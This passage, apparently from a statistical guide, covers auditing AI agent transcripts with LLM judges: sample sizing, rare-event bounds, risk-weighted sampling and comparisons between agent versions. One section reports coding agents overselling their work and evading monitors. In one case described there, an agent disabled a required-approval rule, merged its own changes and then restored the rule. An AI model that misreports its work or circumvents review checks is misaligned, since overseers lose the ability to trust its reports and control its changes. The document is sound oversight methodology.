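| 50,000 | $2,500 | 1,050 | 0.340 points |
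| 100,000 | $5,000 | 1,000 | 0.347 points |

The best plan lowers the standard error by only 3% compared with judging everything. Judging the whole log takes 9% of the budget, so judging less of it pays for only 80 more audits. Even with a free judge and unlimited transcripts, the standard error would only fall to 0.331 points, because we would still have just 1,100 audits to measure the judge's errors. Under the best plan, those errors account for 98% of the variance.

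A better judge would help more than judging fewer transcripts. If the judge's squared correlation with the labels were 0.9 instead of 0.27, the best plan would be to judge about 95,000 transcripts, and the standard error would be 0.13 points. Auditing flagged transcripts at a higher rate also helps far more than judging fewer, since 1,000 audits under Neyman allocation already gave a standard error of 0.26 points. Judging the whole log also has benefits that the formula leaves out, such as finding the individual transcripts that need action.

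The judge would not be worth using if it were much more expensive. In this example, it breaks even at about $4 a transcript, although the condition for a rate below 1 holds up to almost $19. At $10, the plan would meet the condition, but its variance would be 18% higher than that of a plain audit with the same budget.

The formula also assumes that transcripts never run out. With a budget above about $262,000, the best plan would require judging more than the 100,000 transcripts in the log. The auditors should then judge every transcript and spend the rest of the budget on experts.

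### Sizing an audit for a target power

Auditors often start with a question to answer rather than a fixed budget. Suppose a contract tolerates violations in 1% of runs, and the auditors want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of showing a breach, if the true rate is 1.7%. For the 95% interval to exclude 1% that often, the standard error must be at most 0.25 percentage points, which is the 0.7-point gap between the two rates divided by 2.8. A plain audit would need about 2,670 transcripts to achieve this.

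Kim starts from this conventional sample size, n*, and asks which combinations of human and judge ratings give the same precision. With T judge ratings, n human ratings and R² as the estimated squared correlation between them, the variance formula can be rearranged to

n = n*(1 − R²) / (1 − R²·n*/T)

As T grows, n falls towards n*(1 − R²) but never below it. In one of Kim's examples, a study would need 200 human ratings without a judge. With a judge whose R² is 0.7, it needs 65 human ratings if the judge rates 2,000 items, and at least 60 however many items the judge rates.

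With a weak judge, adding judge ratings soon does little to reduce the number of human ratings needed. If the target is the precision of 100 human ratings alone and the judge's R² is 0.1, doubling the judge ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings needed from 95 to 92. At an R² of 0.8, the same doubling reduces them from 33 to 25.

For the contract question, R² is 0.274 and the floor is about 1,940 audits. If the whole log is judged, about 1,960 audits are needed, for a total of $103,000. Kim's formula leaves out prices, but combining it with the 5.1% audit rate gives the cheapest pair, about 38,000 transcripts judged and 1,980 audited, for $101,000. A plain audit would cost about $134,000. Neyman allocation would reduce the number of audits to about 1,110 and the total cost to around $61,000, even with the whole log judged.

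The main danger is overestimating R², which can happen when the pilot is small or doesn't represent the log. If the auditors believed R² was 0.5, they would plan 1,360 audits and have about 65% power instead of 80%. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low value or checking a range of plausible ones.

### Measured savings

In the chatbot experiment mentioned earlier, Angelopoulos and colleagues cut the budget by about 60% on 1,073 comparisons between answers by GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Both raters were language models. The expensive label was the majority of ten evaluations by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one came from a small Gemma model trained to predict that majority. They took the settings for their sampling rules from comparisons between other chatbots. On a subset containing only the comparisons with the highest and lowest uncertainty, they saved about 50%.

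When there was no related data to borrow settings from, the expensive rater labeled the first 200 items. This reduced the error less than borrowed settings did, partly because the plain audit could also use those 200 labels and so started from a fairly precise estimate. In a test on summaries in several languages, the cheap rater was so poor that even a rule that used its true errors saved little. A single fixed audit rate beat the plain audit in every experiment, though these experiments drew items with replacement and so never ran out of data.

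*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) introduces GLIDE, a software library for these estimators, and reports a test on R-Judge, a collection of 568 agent transcripts that experts had labelled safe or risky. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled 65.5% of the transcripts risky, compared with 52.5% for the experts, and its labels had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs.

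GLIDE's *Case Study* simulated 1,000 audits, each with 100 expert labels revealed. The three designs that combined these labels with the judge's verdicts gave 90% intervals 16% to 20% narrower than those from the labels alone, a precision that would otherwise take 143 to 157 labels. The intervals contained the true rate as often as 90% intervals should. Neyman allocation across five application areas, such as finance and programming, produced the largest gain. Sampling by the judge's stated confidence did only slightly better than sampling at random.

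Kim's formula predicts this result fairly well. With T = 568, n = 100 and R² = 0.35, it makes a random audit of 100 transcripts equivalent to 140 plain labels. At the running example's prices, the 568 verdicts would cost about $28 and save over $2,000 in expert time. But more than half of these transcripts were risky, so the 100 labels contained about 52 cases. In the running example, 100 labels would contain one or two, too few for tuning the judge's weight.

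Judging more transcripts helps more when the judge is good. In a simulation by Merad and colleagues where the judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.9 with human labels, 500 human labels and another 1,000 transcripts with only a verdict gave an estimate as precise as about 1,100 human labels alone would. With unlimited verdicts, the same 500 labels would have been as informative as about 2,600.

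### Direct auditing or judge calibration

Some evaluators use human labels only to measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity, then apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to its count. Choi and colleagues worked out when this takes fewer labels than a plain random audit. Define

A = [ p√(Se(1 − Se)) + (1 − p)√(Sp(1 − Sp)) ]² / J²

where J is the Youden index. Calibration saves labels if A is less than p(1 − p), assuming unlimited free verdicts and the ideal mix of true cases and non-cases among the labels. If verdicts cost money, calibration is cheaper overall only if

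[ √A + √( (c_J/c_A)·q(1 − q)/J² ) ]² < p(1 − p)

where q is the share of transcripts the judge flags. The target precision cancels out, so asking for a more precise estimate does not change which method is cheaper.

Eight models judged each other's answers to exam questions, giving 56 pairs of judge and answering model. On text questions, calibration needed fewer labels than a plain audit for only 6 of the 56 pairs. For those six, calibration became cheaper once a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from 9 cents to $21.55. For the other 50, no label price would make it cheaper. On questions that included images, calibration did not need fewer labels than a plain audit for any of the 56 pairs.

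A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to whether using it would save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but calibrating it would take four times as many labels as a plain audit. The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, had an accuracy of 89% and needed about 30% fewer labels than a plain audit. These figures make calibration look better than it is, because they leave out the work of finding enough correct and incorrect answers to label.

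The judge in the running example also fails, because A (0.0404) is larger than p(1 − p) (0.0166). Calibration would therefore take 2.4 times as many labels as a plain audit. But with Tenenbein's estimator, 1,000 random audits combined with the same judge's verdicts gave an estimate as precise as 1,380 plain audits would.

Choi and colleagues' results show the same contrast. On the image questions, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4% of correct answers and 40.2% of incorrect ones. Those rates imply that a label is worth a quarter of a plain label when used for calibration, but 1.24 plain labels when used in Tenenbein's estimator. So a judge that fails the calibration test can still make a random audit more precise.

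### From pilot to final audit

The GLIDE tutorial *Cost estimates available* simulates a pilot followed by a larger audit. The log contains 8,150 conversations, of which 10% have invented facts, but the judge reports only 5%. Judge verdicts cost 5 cents each, human labels cost $10 each, and the budget is $6,000. A pilot of 150 conversations, labelled by both the judge and people, led to an audit rate of 9.3%. The pilot put the rate of invented facts at 14.7%, well above the true 10%, but the audit rate was close to the 8.9% that the simulation's true values would give.

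The remaining money paid for 425 human labels and 4,669 verdicts. The final 95% interval extended 2.0 points either way, compared with about 2.4 if the whole budget had gone to human labels. The software reports an effective sample size of 1,374, but this is relative to a Horvitz-Thompson estimate from the same unequally sampled labels, which is less precise than a plain audit. A plain audit of about 800 labels would give an interval of the same width.

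For the contract question in the running example, the auditors could proceed as follows:

1. **Set the precision.** An 80% chance of detecting a rate of 1.7% against a limit of 1% requires a standard error of 0.25 points.
2. **Judge a first sample.** They fix the judge's version and prompt and run it on 10,000 random transcripts for $500. It flags about 300.
3. **Audit a pilot.** They audit 50 flagged and 200 unflagged transcripts for $12,500. A typical pilot finds 20 cases in the first group and one in the second. Adding half a case and one transcript to each group, as Choi and colleagues do, gives rates of 40.2% and 0.75%.
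4. **Check that the judge is worth its price.** These rates imply an R² of 0.24, which would justify paying up to $3.40 per verdict. The judge costs 5 cents.
5. **Choose the two numbers.** With a constant audit rate, the auditors would judge about 42,000 transcripts and audit 2,340, for $119,000. With Neyman allocation, they would judge 40,000 and audit 1,570, for about $80,500.
6. **Repeat the calculation with less favourable values.** The pilot has a 37% chance of finding no case among the unflagged transcripts. The plan would then call for only 650 audits, and the true standard error would be 0.33 points. Planning as if the pilot had found one case avoids this.
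7. **Draw the final audit.** The auditors fix its size, then draw at random within each stratum from all the judged transcripts, including those in the pilot.

If the budget allows only a small final audit, it may be better to ignore the judge. Mani and colleagues suggest choosing plausible ranges for the share of transcripts flagged and for the share of verdicts that are correct among flagged and unflagged transcripts, then calculating each estimator's variance across those ranges. In their illustration, no estimator was best across all the ranges with 20 labels, but the tuned estimator was with 50 labels. Merad and colleagues recommend at least 50 labels per stratum for ordinary confidence intervals. Fifty is too few for rare behaviour, since a sample of 50 unflagged transcripts in the running example would have only about a 22% chance of including any true case.

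The pilot's labels can also contribute to the final estimate. Angelopoulos and colleagues average the pilot and main estimates, with weights based on variances calculated from the pilot. These weights can depend on how many cases the pilot found, which may introduce a small bias. Choosing the weight before the pilot avoids this bias. In the running example, giving the pilot a weight of 10% would lower the final standard error from 0.21 to 0.20 points.

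## Estimating rare and severe behaviour

In the running example, 1,685 of the 100,000 transcripts contain unauthorised actions, enough for an audit of 1,000 to find some. The most serious behaviour is usually much rarer. Suppose that in 10 of the transcripts the agent destroys data that nobody can restore. The auditors need different samples depending on whether they want to find these transcripts, so that engineers can fix the cause, or to estimate how many there are.

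### Finding cases and counting them

A random audit is a poor way to find rare cases. In an audit of 1,000 transcripts, each of the ten cases has a 1% chance of being sampled, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%. To raise that chance to 95%, experts would have to grade about 25,900 random transcripts, which would cost $1.3 million.

Searching where the cases are likely to be is much cheaper. If the judge gives every transcript a risk score, and nine of the ten cases are among the 1,000 highest-scoring transcripts, experts can find those nine for $50,000. The auditors can also search for deletion commands or check transcripts that users complained about. These searches don't require known audit probabilities, because one confirmed case proves that the behaviour occurs.

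But, like an audit of only the flagged transcripts, this search cannot show how many cases remain among the other 99,000.

At this prevalence, a random audit's estimate of the number of cases is of little use, and an upper limit calculated from the same audit is more informative. About nine audits in ten find no cases and give an estimate of zero. The others give an estimate of at least 100, because each sampled transcript represents 100 in the log. The estimates average 10, the true number, but no single audit can produce a figure close to it.

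One design can serve both aims. The auditors read all 1,000 high-risk transcripts, so each has an audit probability of 1, and add a random sample of the rest. Cases they knew about before the draw can go into a separate stratum, where each counts once.

### Upper limits when an audit finds nothing

If a share p of transcripts are cases, a random audit of n contains none with a probability of about (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

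1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
3. p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

Statisticians call this the rule of three. An audit of 1,000 transcripts that finds no destroyed data gives a one-sided upper limit of 0.3%, or 300 transcripts in the full log, which is 30 times the actual number. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is higher, about 3.7/n, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on that side.

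Lowering the limit to 10 transcripts would take 25,900 audits, the same number as finding one of the ten, and all of them would have to be clean. (The rule of three gives 30,000 because it doesn't adjust for the audit covering a quarter of the log.) The limit also assumes that experts recognise every case they read. If they recognise only 80%, the limit rises from 0.3% to 0.375%.

The same arithmetic applies within a stratum. Neyman allocation assigned 823 of the 1,000 audits to unflagged transcripts. If experts found no unauthorised action in any of them, the rate among unflagged transcripts could still be 0.36%, which would mean about 350 missed cases.

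### Intervals for a handful of cases

An interval of two standard errors either side of an estimate relies on the estimate being roughly normally distributed. The estimate is not normally distributed when there are few cases, because the number found moves in whole steps and cannot fall below zero. The calculated standard error also depends on that number, so an audit that happens to find too few cases gives an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow.

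*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that adding a single observation can sharply change how often a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate. When the true rate is 0.5%, as it is among unflagged transcripts in the running example, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with a sample of 591, but only 79.2% of the time with a sample of 592.

The drop comes from samples with exactly one case, which make up about 15% of all samples. The upper end of their interval is about 2.96/n, which is just above the true rate of 0.5% when n is 591 and just below it when n is 592, so at 592 all of these intervals miss the true rate. Coverage recovers as n grows, then drops again, to 85.2% at 954.

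Auditors need many cases before they can safely use the normal approximation. *Confidence Intervals for Proportion Estimates in Complex Samples for Performance Audits* (Ashley, Lee and Barden) reproduces a table by the statistician William Cochran that requires about 80 cases in the sample when the event is very rare. Finding 80 missed cases among the unflagged transcripts would take about 16,000 audits and cost about $800,000. The US Government Accountability Office, where Ashley and colleagues work, has a rule against using the normal approximation for any estimate below 5% or above 95%.

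Two common alternatives work with small counts. The exact interval, also known as the Clopper-Pearson interval, leaves out a rate only if it would produce a count as high as the observed one, or as low, less than 2.5% of the time. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, and often more. The Wilson or score interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the estimate. It contains every rate p for which

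|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n)

Its coverage stays close to 95% on average but can fall below it. For an audit of 823 unflagged transcripts, the three methods give these 95% intervals for the number of missed cases in the log:

| Cases found | Normal approximation | Exact | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 434 | 0 to 451 |
| 1 | −113 to 349 | 3 to 655 | 21 to 664 |
| 4 | 11 to 932 | 129 to 1,203 | 183 to 1,206 |

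The true number is 485. When the sample contains a single case, the normal interval excludes 485 and includes negative numbers, while the other two intervals contain 485.

Brown and colleagues recommend the Agresti-Coull interval for samples above 40. It adds roughly two cases and two non-cases to the data, then applies the ordinary formula. They consider the exact interval needlessly wide, but its extra width matters less in a safety audit, where understating a risk is usually worse than overstating it.

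### Limits for weighted audits

These intervals assume that every audited transcript has the same weight. Korn and Graubard (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, proposed a simple adaptation for samples with unequal weights. It replaces the number of audits with an effective sample size,

n* = p̂(1 − p̂) / (estimated variance of p̂)

and the number of cases with n*·p̂, then applies the exact formula. The effective sample size is the size of a plain audit that would be equally precise. Kott, Andersson and Nerman, in *Two-Sided Coverage Intervals for Small Proportions Based on Survey Data*, take up the same problem for the Wilson interval.

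When the audit finds no cases, the estimated variance is zero and the method of Korn and Graubard cannot compute the effective sample size n*, so it uses the actual number of audits instead. Ashley and colleagues simulated a design that took half the audits from a stratum containing 5% of the population. The intervals contained the true rate much less often than they should have, because of the samples in which no cases were found.

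The error can be large. If the auditors draw 900 flagged and 100 unflagged transcripts and find no cases of destroyed data, the fallback gives an upper limit of 0.3%, or 300 transcripts. But finding no cases in 100 unflagged transcripts does not rule out a rate of 3% among all 97,000 unflagged ones, or about 2,900 cases.

*Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (Bayer, Fay and Graubard, 2022) describes a method that avoids this. The method treats the estimate as a weighted sum of rare events and calculates the upper limit as if the audit had found one more case, with the largest weight of any audited transcript. If the audit finds no cases, the one-sided 95% limit is three times the largest weight, which extends the rule of three to weighted data. In the audit of 900 and 100, the largest weight is 970 transcripts, so the limit is about 2,900.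 Under Neyman allocation, the largest weight is 118, so the limit is about 350.

The method also works when the audit finds some cases. The typical Neyman audit described earlier found 71 cases among the flagged transcripts and 4 among the unflagged ones, which gave an estimate of 1.67%. This method gives an interval of 1.2% to 2.4%, compared with 1.2% to 2.2% under the normal approximation. Korn and Graubard's method would give a wider interval, 1.0% to 2.7%, under the usual rule that n* may not exceed the number of audits, because that rule discards the precision gained from stratifying. In simulations by Bayer and colleagues, their intervals appeared to reach at least the stated coverage throughout. Another version also accounts for uncertainty about a test's sensitivity and specificity.

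### Sampling in proportion to risk

If the judge gives risk scores, the auditors can make each transcript's chance of selection proportional to its score. In the simplest version they make n separate draws, and each draw selects transcript i with probability dᵢ, its score divided by the sum of all scores. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published the matching estimator in 1943:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ yᵢ/(N·dᵢ), summed over the draws

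A transcript drawn twice counts twice. The estimator is unbiased as long as every case has some chance of selection, because each draw then contributes, on average, Σ dᵢ·yᵢ/(N·dᵢ) = (1/N) Σ yᵢ = p.

If the 1,000 high-risk transcripts in the example each have a score of 99 and the other 99,000 each have a score of 1, half of the draws go to high-risk transcripts. With 1,000 draws, a high-risk case counts as 2 transcripts each time it is drawn, and a low-risk case counts as 198.

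The estimated number of cases has a standard error of 15, compared with 32 for a plain random audit. The one case with a low risk score accounts for 92% of the variance. If it had scored high like the other nine, the standard error would be 4.5.

Most audits give no sign of the problem, as with the very small audit probabilities described earlier. About 199 in 200 miss the low-risk case and give an estimate of around nine cases, with a calculated standard error of about four. An auditor might then conclude that the log contains fewer than 20 cases, but the roughly 500 clean low-risk draws cannot rule out nearly 600 more.

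How well sampling in proportion to risk works depends on how the low scores are set. Even if the scores were accurate probabilities, sampling in proportion to their square roots would give a lower variance, for the same reason that Neyman allocation uses standard deviations rather than rates.

### Daily measurement at Pinterest

Pinterest has used risk-weighted sampling every day for over a year to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system. Its target is the share of views that go to violating content, so an item with a million views counts a million times as much as an item with one. The system works in four steps:

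1. **Weight the items.** Each item's weight is its number of views that day times its risk score from an existing safety model, plus a small constant in the score so that no weight is zero. Items without a score receive a typical one, which keeps new content in the sample.
2. **Draw the sample.** The program gives each item a random key, −ln(U)/w, where U is a random number between 0 and 1 and w is the weight. It keeps the items with the smallest keys, so one pass over the data is enough. Typical samples contain 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy.
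3. **Label the items.** A language model applies the written policy to each sampled item.
4. **Estimate the rate.** With Cᵢ for an item's views, the estimate is Σ(Cᵢyᵢ/dᵢ) / Σ(Cᵢ/dᵢ), the estimated views of violating content divided by the estimated views of all content.

The program also stores each sampled item's views by country and by part of the site, so the same sample gives a rate for each country and each part.

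Sampling by risk score as well as views multiplied the share of violating items in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, so Dobi and colleagues also simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations. In the simulation, using the risk score narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%.

Samples with more violations sometimes gave less precise estimates. When Dobi and colleagues raised the risk score to the fourth power, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few items with extreme weights dominated every estimate. They advise favouring risky items only as much as needed to get enough violations. In tests with a less accurate risk score, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true rate on average, but the intervals became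 27% to 63% wider.

The published intervals use the normal approximation, with a variance calculated from the weighted differences between each label and the estimated rate. The system also resamples each day's draws many times and recalculates the estimate each time, which reveals days when a few heavily weighted items determine the result. If an alert follows, the model relabels the same items and experts review the most influential violations before anyone accepts the change as real.

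These safeguards cannot correct the language model's mistakes, because its labels are used in place of reference labels. False positives distort estimates most when cases are rare, as with the judge in the running example. If the true rate is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% means that about half of the violations the model reports are false. Human experts' false positives have the same effect. If the experts in the running example wrongly reported destroyed data in one of every 10,000 clean transcripts, they would add ten false cases to the ten real ones over the whole log.

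To measure these errors, people check a random subsample of the labelled items, also drawn with known probabilities. Because the error rates come from the content being measured, they avoid the transport bias of a separate calibration set. Dobi and colleagues apply the Rogan-Gladen correction only when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change they want to detect. Otherwise they publish the uncorrected rate. This is reasonable for tracking a trend if the error rates are stable, but the published rate can be too high by up to about a tenth.

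The human-checked subsample could also correct the model's labels directly through Tenenbein's estimator, which is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction.

### Severe misbehaviour in real coding sessions

The research organisation Transluce measured two rare kinds of misbehaviour by coding agents in ordinary use. Its paper *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 sessions, some from its own staff and the rest from the public dataset SWE-chat. "Overselling" means giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supports, for example by reporting that tests passed when the agent never ran them. "Monitor evasion" means weakening a check on the agent's work without the user's permission.

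A case is severe if it is flagrant or has serious consequences. In one severe case, an agent removed the rule requiring another person to approve changes to the main code, merged its own changes, and then restored the rule. In a milder case, an agent skipped the automatic checks when saving its work, but a person still had to review the work before it could reach the main code.

Transluce's researchers used a language model, Claude Fable, to turn a description of each behaviour into a detailed rubric, then revised the rubrics by hand. They ran the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read cases marked as severe, and compared the verdicts with a small hand-labelled set. For every case marked as severe, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then wrote the best argument that the behaviour was absent and decided whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics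 again. The judge that applied the rubrics was Claude Opus 5.

| Sessions | Behaviour | Sessions judged | Any case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce staff | Monitor evasion | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Transluce staff | Overselling | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Chance cannot explain the gap in severe monitor evasion between the two groups. The 0.0% represents at most one session, and even one session would put the upper 95% limit at 0.13%. The gap could come from the users, their tasks, their instructions or the models they chose.

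One user accounted for 41 of the roughly 95 severe monitor-evasion cases in SWE-chat. Transluce suggests that this user's sessions contained explicit rules for code review, which gave the agents more to violate. Many other sessions had no review process to evade. The overall rate of 1.9% is therefore an average over very different sessions, and the cases from other users amount to about 1.1% of all 4,990 sessions. A confidence interval that treats the sessions as independent is also too narrow, because it ignores clustering by user.

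The rates also don't describe coding agents in general, because the sessions come from developers who work in public code repositories and chose to publish their logs. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), who collected the sessions for *SWE-chat*, warn that these early adopters may not represent other users. By September 2026 the dataset had grown to almost 18,000 sessions, more than three times as many as Transluce judged.

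Transluce designed its checks mainly to remove false positives among severe cases. The verifier reviewed only sessions that the judge had marked as severe, so it could lower the count but not raise it. The rubrics also require the judge to treat a case as not severe when the evidence is unclear. Transluce acknowledges that misleading omissions are harder to detect than active misbehaviour, partly because the judge has to check the entire transcript. These factors make missed cases more likely, but the small hand-labelled set cannot show how many there are.

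A random audit of the roughly 4,900 SWE-chat sessions without a severe monitor-evasion verdict would provide that estimate. Reading 300 of them would cost $15,000 at the running example's prices. If experts found no severe cases, the upper limit on the share of severe cases missed would be 1% of these sessions, or about 49. Assuming that all the existing severe verdicts are correct, the upper limit on the overall rate would then be about 2.9%. If experts found three severe cases, the estimated overall rate would rise from 1.9% to 2.9%, and the exact 95% interval for the number of missed sessions would be about 10 to 140.

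Some of those audits should go to the roughly 640 sessions that the judge labelled as monitor evasion but not as severe. A severe case that the judge underrated would be in that group, and if 300 audits were spread evenly over all 4,900 sessions, experts would read only about 39 of these 640.

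## Comparing agent versions and checking results repeatedly

Developers often audit an agent to decide whether a new version is better than the old one. Even when the same judge grades both versions, subtracting one judged rate from the other removes the judge's errors only if the judge errs equally often and in the same direction on both versions' transcripts.

### How judge errors distort a difference

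Write p_o and p_n for the true rates of the old and new versions, q_o and q_n for the judged rates, and J_o for the judge's Youden index on the old version's transcripts. Li uses a classical result on measurement error to split the judged difference into two parts:

q_n − q_o = J_o(p_n − p_o) + δ

δ = p_n(Se_n − Se_o) + (1 − p_n)(Sp_o − Sp_n)

The first part is the true difference multiplied by the Youden index, which shrinks it, an effect called attenuation. The second part, δ, comes from changes in the judge's error rates between versions. If those rates stay the same, δ is zero, and the judged difference has the right sign but is too small. With the judge in the running example, a true fall of one percentage point would then show up as a fall of 0.69 points.

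A non-zero δ can reverse the result. Suppose a new version lowers the true rate of unauthorised actions from 1.685% to 1.2%, but its transcripts cause more false alarms, so specificity falls from 98.2% to 97.5%. The judged rate then rises from 3.0% to 3.3%.

Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old version's error rates makes this worse. The correction removes the attenuation but leaves the transport bias derived earlier, which here equals δ/J_o. The corrected rate for the new version is 2.15%, almost one percentage point too high, whereas the uncorrected difference is off by 0.81 points.

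A random audit solves the problem only if each version gets its own correction. Mozer shows what happens when analysts pool the labels and apply one average correction to both groups. The correction adds the same number to both judged rates, so it drops out when they subtract one from the other. The remaining bias is

(average of label − verdict, old version) − (average of label − verdict, new version)

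In the example this is −1.315 − (−2.125) = 0.81 points, which equals the error of the raw judged difference. With equal audits of both versions, the pooled correction gives 1.28% for the old version and 1.60% for the new one. That correction would still show a rise even if experts had graded every transcript in both logs.

Correcting each version separately removes the bias, but the difference between versions then includes sampling error from both audit samples. With 1,000 audits per version under Neyman allocation, the standard error of the difference is about 0.35 percentage points. Detecting the fall from 1.685% to 1.2% with 80% probability would take about 4,000 audits per version, at a total cost of $400,000.

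### Judging successive coding agents

Li measured these errors on real upgrades. All 35 coding agents in the study ran on mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that lets different models work on code. Before collecting any verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions, 12 of them model upgrades such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. Three judges graded the agents' patches for 250 SWE-bench Verified issues, which gave 60 comparisons to check against the executed tests.

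Li detected a change in the judge's errors between versions in 32 of the 60 comparisons. In simulations where the judge's errors depended only on the issue and on whether the patch worked, about 1% of comparisons met the same criterion. The judged differences were off by 3.8 points on average, while half of the true differences were smaller than five points.

The errors mostly favoured the newer version. Changes in the judges' errors added an average of 6.8 points to its apparent improvement, and attenuation reduced that improvement by about 4.0, leaving a net bias of 2.8 points. When Li compared agents on the same issues, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the weaker half. The same pattern appeared in eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, on the same 250 issues.

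It is unclear why this happens. Li tested whether agents persuade judges to accept bad work by randomly adding the agent's own closing message to what the judge read. The message changed acceptance of failed patches by −1.5 to +0.6 points, depending on the judge, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero.

In eight of the 60 comparisons, the judge's 95% interval showed an improvement that the tests did not confirm, and in three the judge missed an improvement that the tests showed. One upgrade of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the share of issues solved by 0.4 points, but two judges estimated gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points. In none of the comparisons did a judge confidently show a change in the opposite direction from a confident test result.

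That happened with the customer-service agents. On retail tasks, GPT-4o scored 9.0 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the database check but 17.8 points higher when GPT-6 Sol was the judge. Part of the disagreement came from the rule on tool calls described earlier, so a team that cares about that rule might prefer the judge's grades.

Reusing the old version's error rates to correct the coding comparisons raised their average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 worse. The judges' median Youden indices were only 0.19 to 0.38, so the correction multiplied both δ and the sampling noise by roughly three to five. Noise explains only part of the increase, because the correction raised the average error by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 for simulated judges with consistent errors, compared with 5.2 for the real ones. The increase also depends on the judge, and was smaller for Claude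 Opus 5.5 (from 3.5 to 5.2 points), which graded only part of the sample before an outage.

### Paired audits

Li recommends auditing the difference directly:

1. Draw n tasks at random from those that both versions have attempted.
2. Obtain reference labels for both versions' runs on each task.
3. Subtract the old version's label from the new one's, which gives 1, 0 or −1 for each task.
4. Average these differences, and adjust the average with the tuned difference estimator, using the judge's paired differences on all the tasks.

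Suppose both versions are audited on the same n tasks. If the labels of each version have variance σ² and the two sets of labels have correlation r across tasks, the average difference has variance 2σ²(1 − r)/n. Auditing n separate tasks for each version would give 2σ²/n. The median correlation for the coding agents was 0.615, so pairing removed about 60% of the variance.

With 80 labelled tasks, using the judge narrowed the 95% interval by only about 5%, from 14.9 points wide to 14.2. Giving the judge's verdicts full weight widened it to 19.8 points.

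A judge helps to estimate a single success rate partly because it can tell which tasks an agent is likely to solve. Two versions of an agent mostly solve the same tasks, so subtracting their labels has already removed that information. What remains are the tasks that only one version solved. For a judge with consistent errors, Li derives

paired gain = single-rate gain × (1 − r)/(1 − r_e)

where the gain is the proportional increase in the effective number of labels, and r_e is the correlation between the judge's errors on the two versions. For the coding agents, the judge was worth 13% more labels when estimating one version's rate but only 8% more when estimating a difference. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a similar drop among chatbot answers. A judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only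 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

Li also calculated how many tasks a paired audit needs if the two versions' success rates differ by five percentage points, their outcomes differ on a quarter of the tasks, and the auditors want 80% power. The judge here has a paired correlation of 0.46, about twice the median for the coding agents.

| Target | Tasks without judge | Tasks with judge |
|---|---|---|
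| Difference in a pool of 300 tasks | 217 | 202 |
| Difference in a pool of 500 tasks | 305 | 276 |
| Difference on future tasks | 778 | 613 |

A benchmark of 500 tasks therefore cannot reliably detect a five-point difference on future tasks, even if experts label all of it. In very small paired audits, the tuned weight is also unreliable. With 20 tasks, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference 89.5% of the time. Li suggests using at least 40 tasks.

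Pairing requires both versions to attempt the same tasks. Logs from ordinary use rarely allow this, so developers would have to replay old tasks with the new version.

### Transcripts from the same user or repository

Transcripts from one user, code repository or task tend to resemble each other. Suppose the auditors pick 100 users at random and read ten transcripts from each. If some users' instructions invite violations, the tenth transcript from one user is less informative than the first from another. The design effect measures this loss as the factor by which the variance grows:

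design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of audited transcripts per cluster, and r is the intraclass correlation, the share of the labels' variance that lies between clusters. With m = 10 and r = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 1,000 transcripts then give the same precision as 526 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.41 to 0.56 points. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a design effect of 3.4 for 25 transcripts per cluster at the same correlation. A correlation of 0.1 is realistic for agents. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports values of 0.08 to 0.16 for three measures of agent behaviour in sessions grouped by repository.

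A simple random audit needs no such correction to estimate the rate in the log, because it selects each transcript separately. Auditors need the correction when they select whole clusters or want a long-run rate that covers new users. If only 50 users had produced all 100,000 transcripts, a random audit of 1,000 would contain about 20 from each. At r = 0.1 the design effect would be 2.9, and the standard error for the long-run rate would be 0.69 points.

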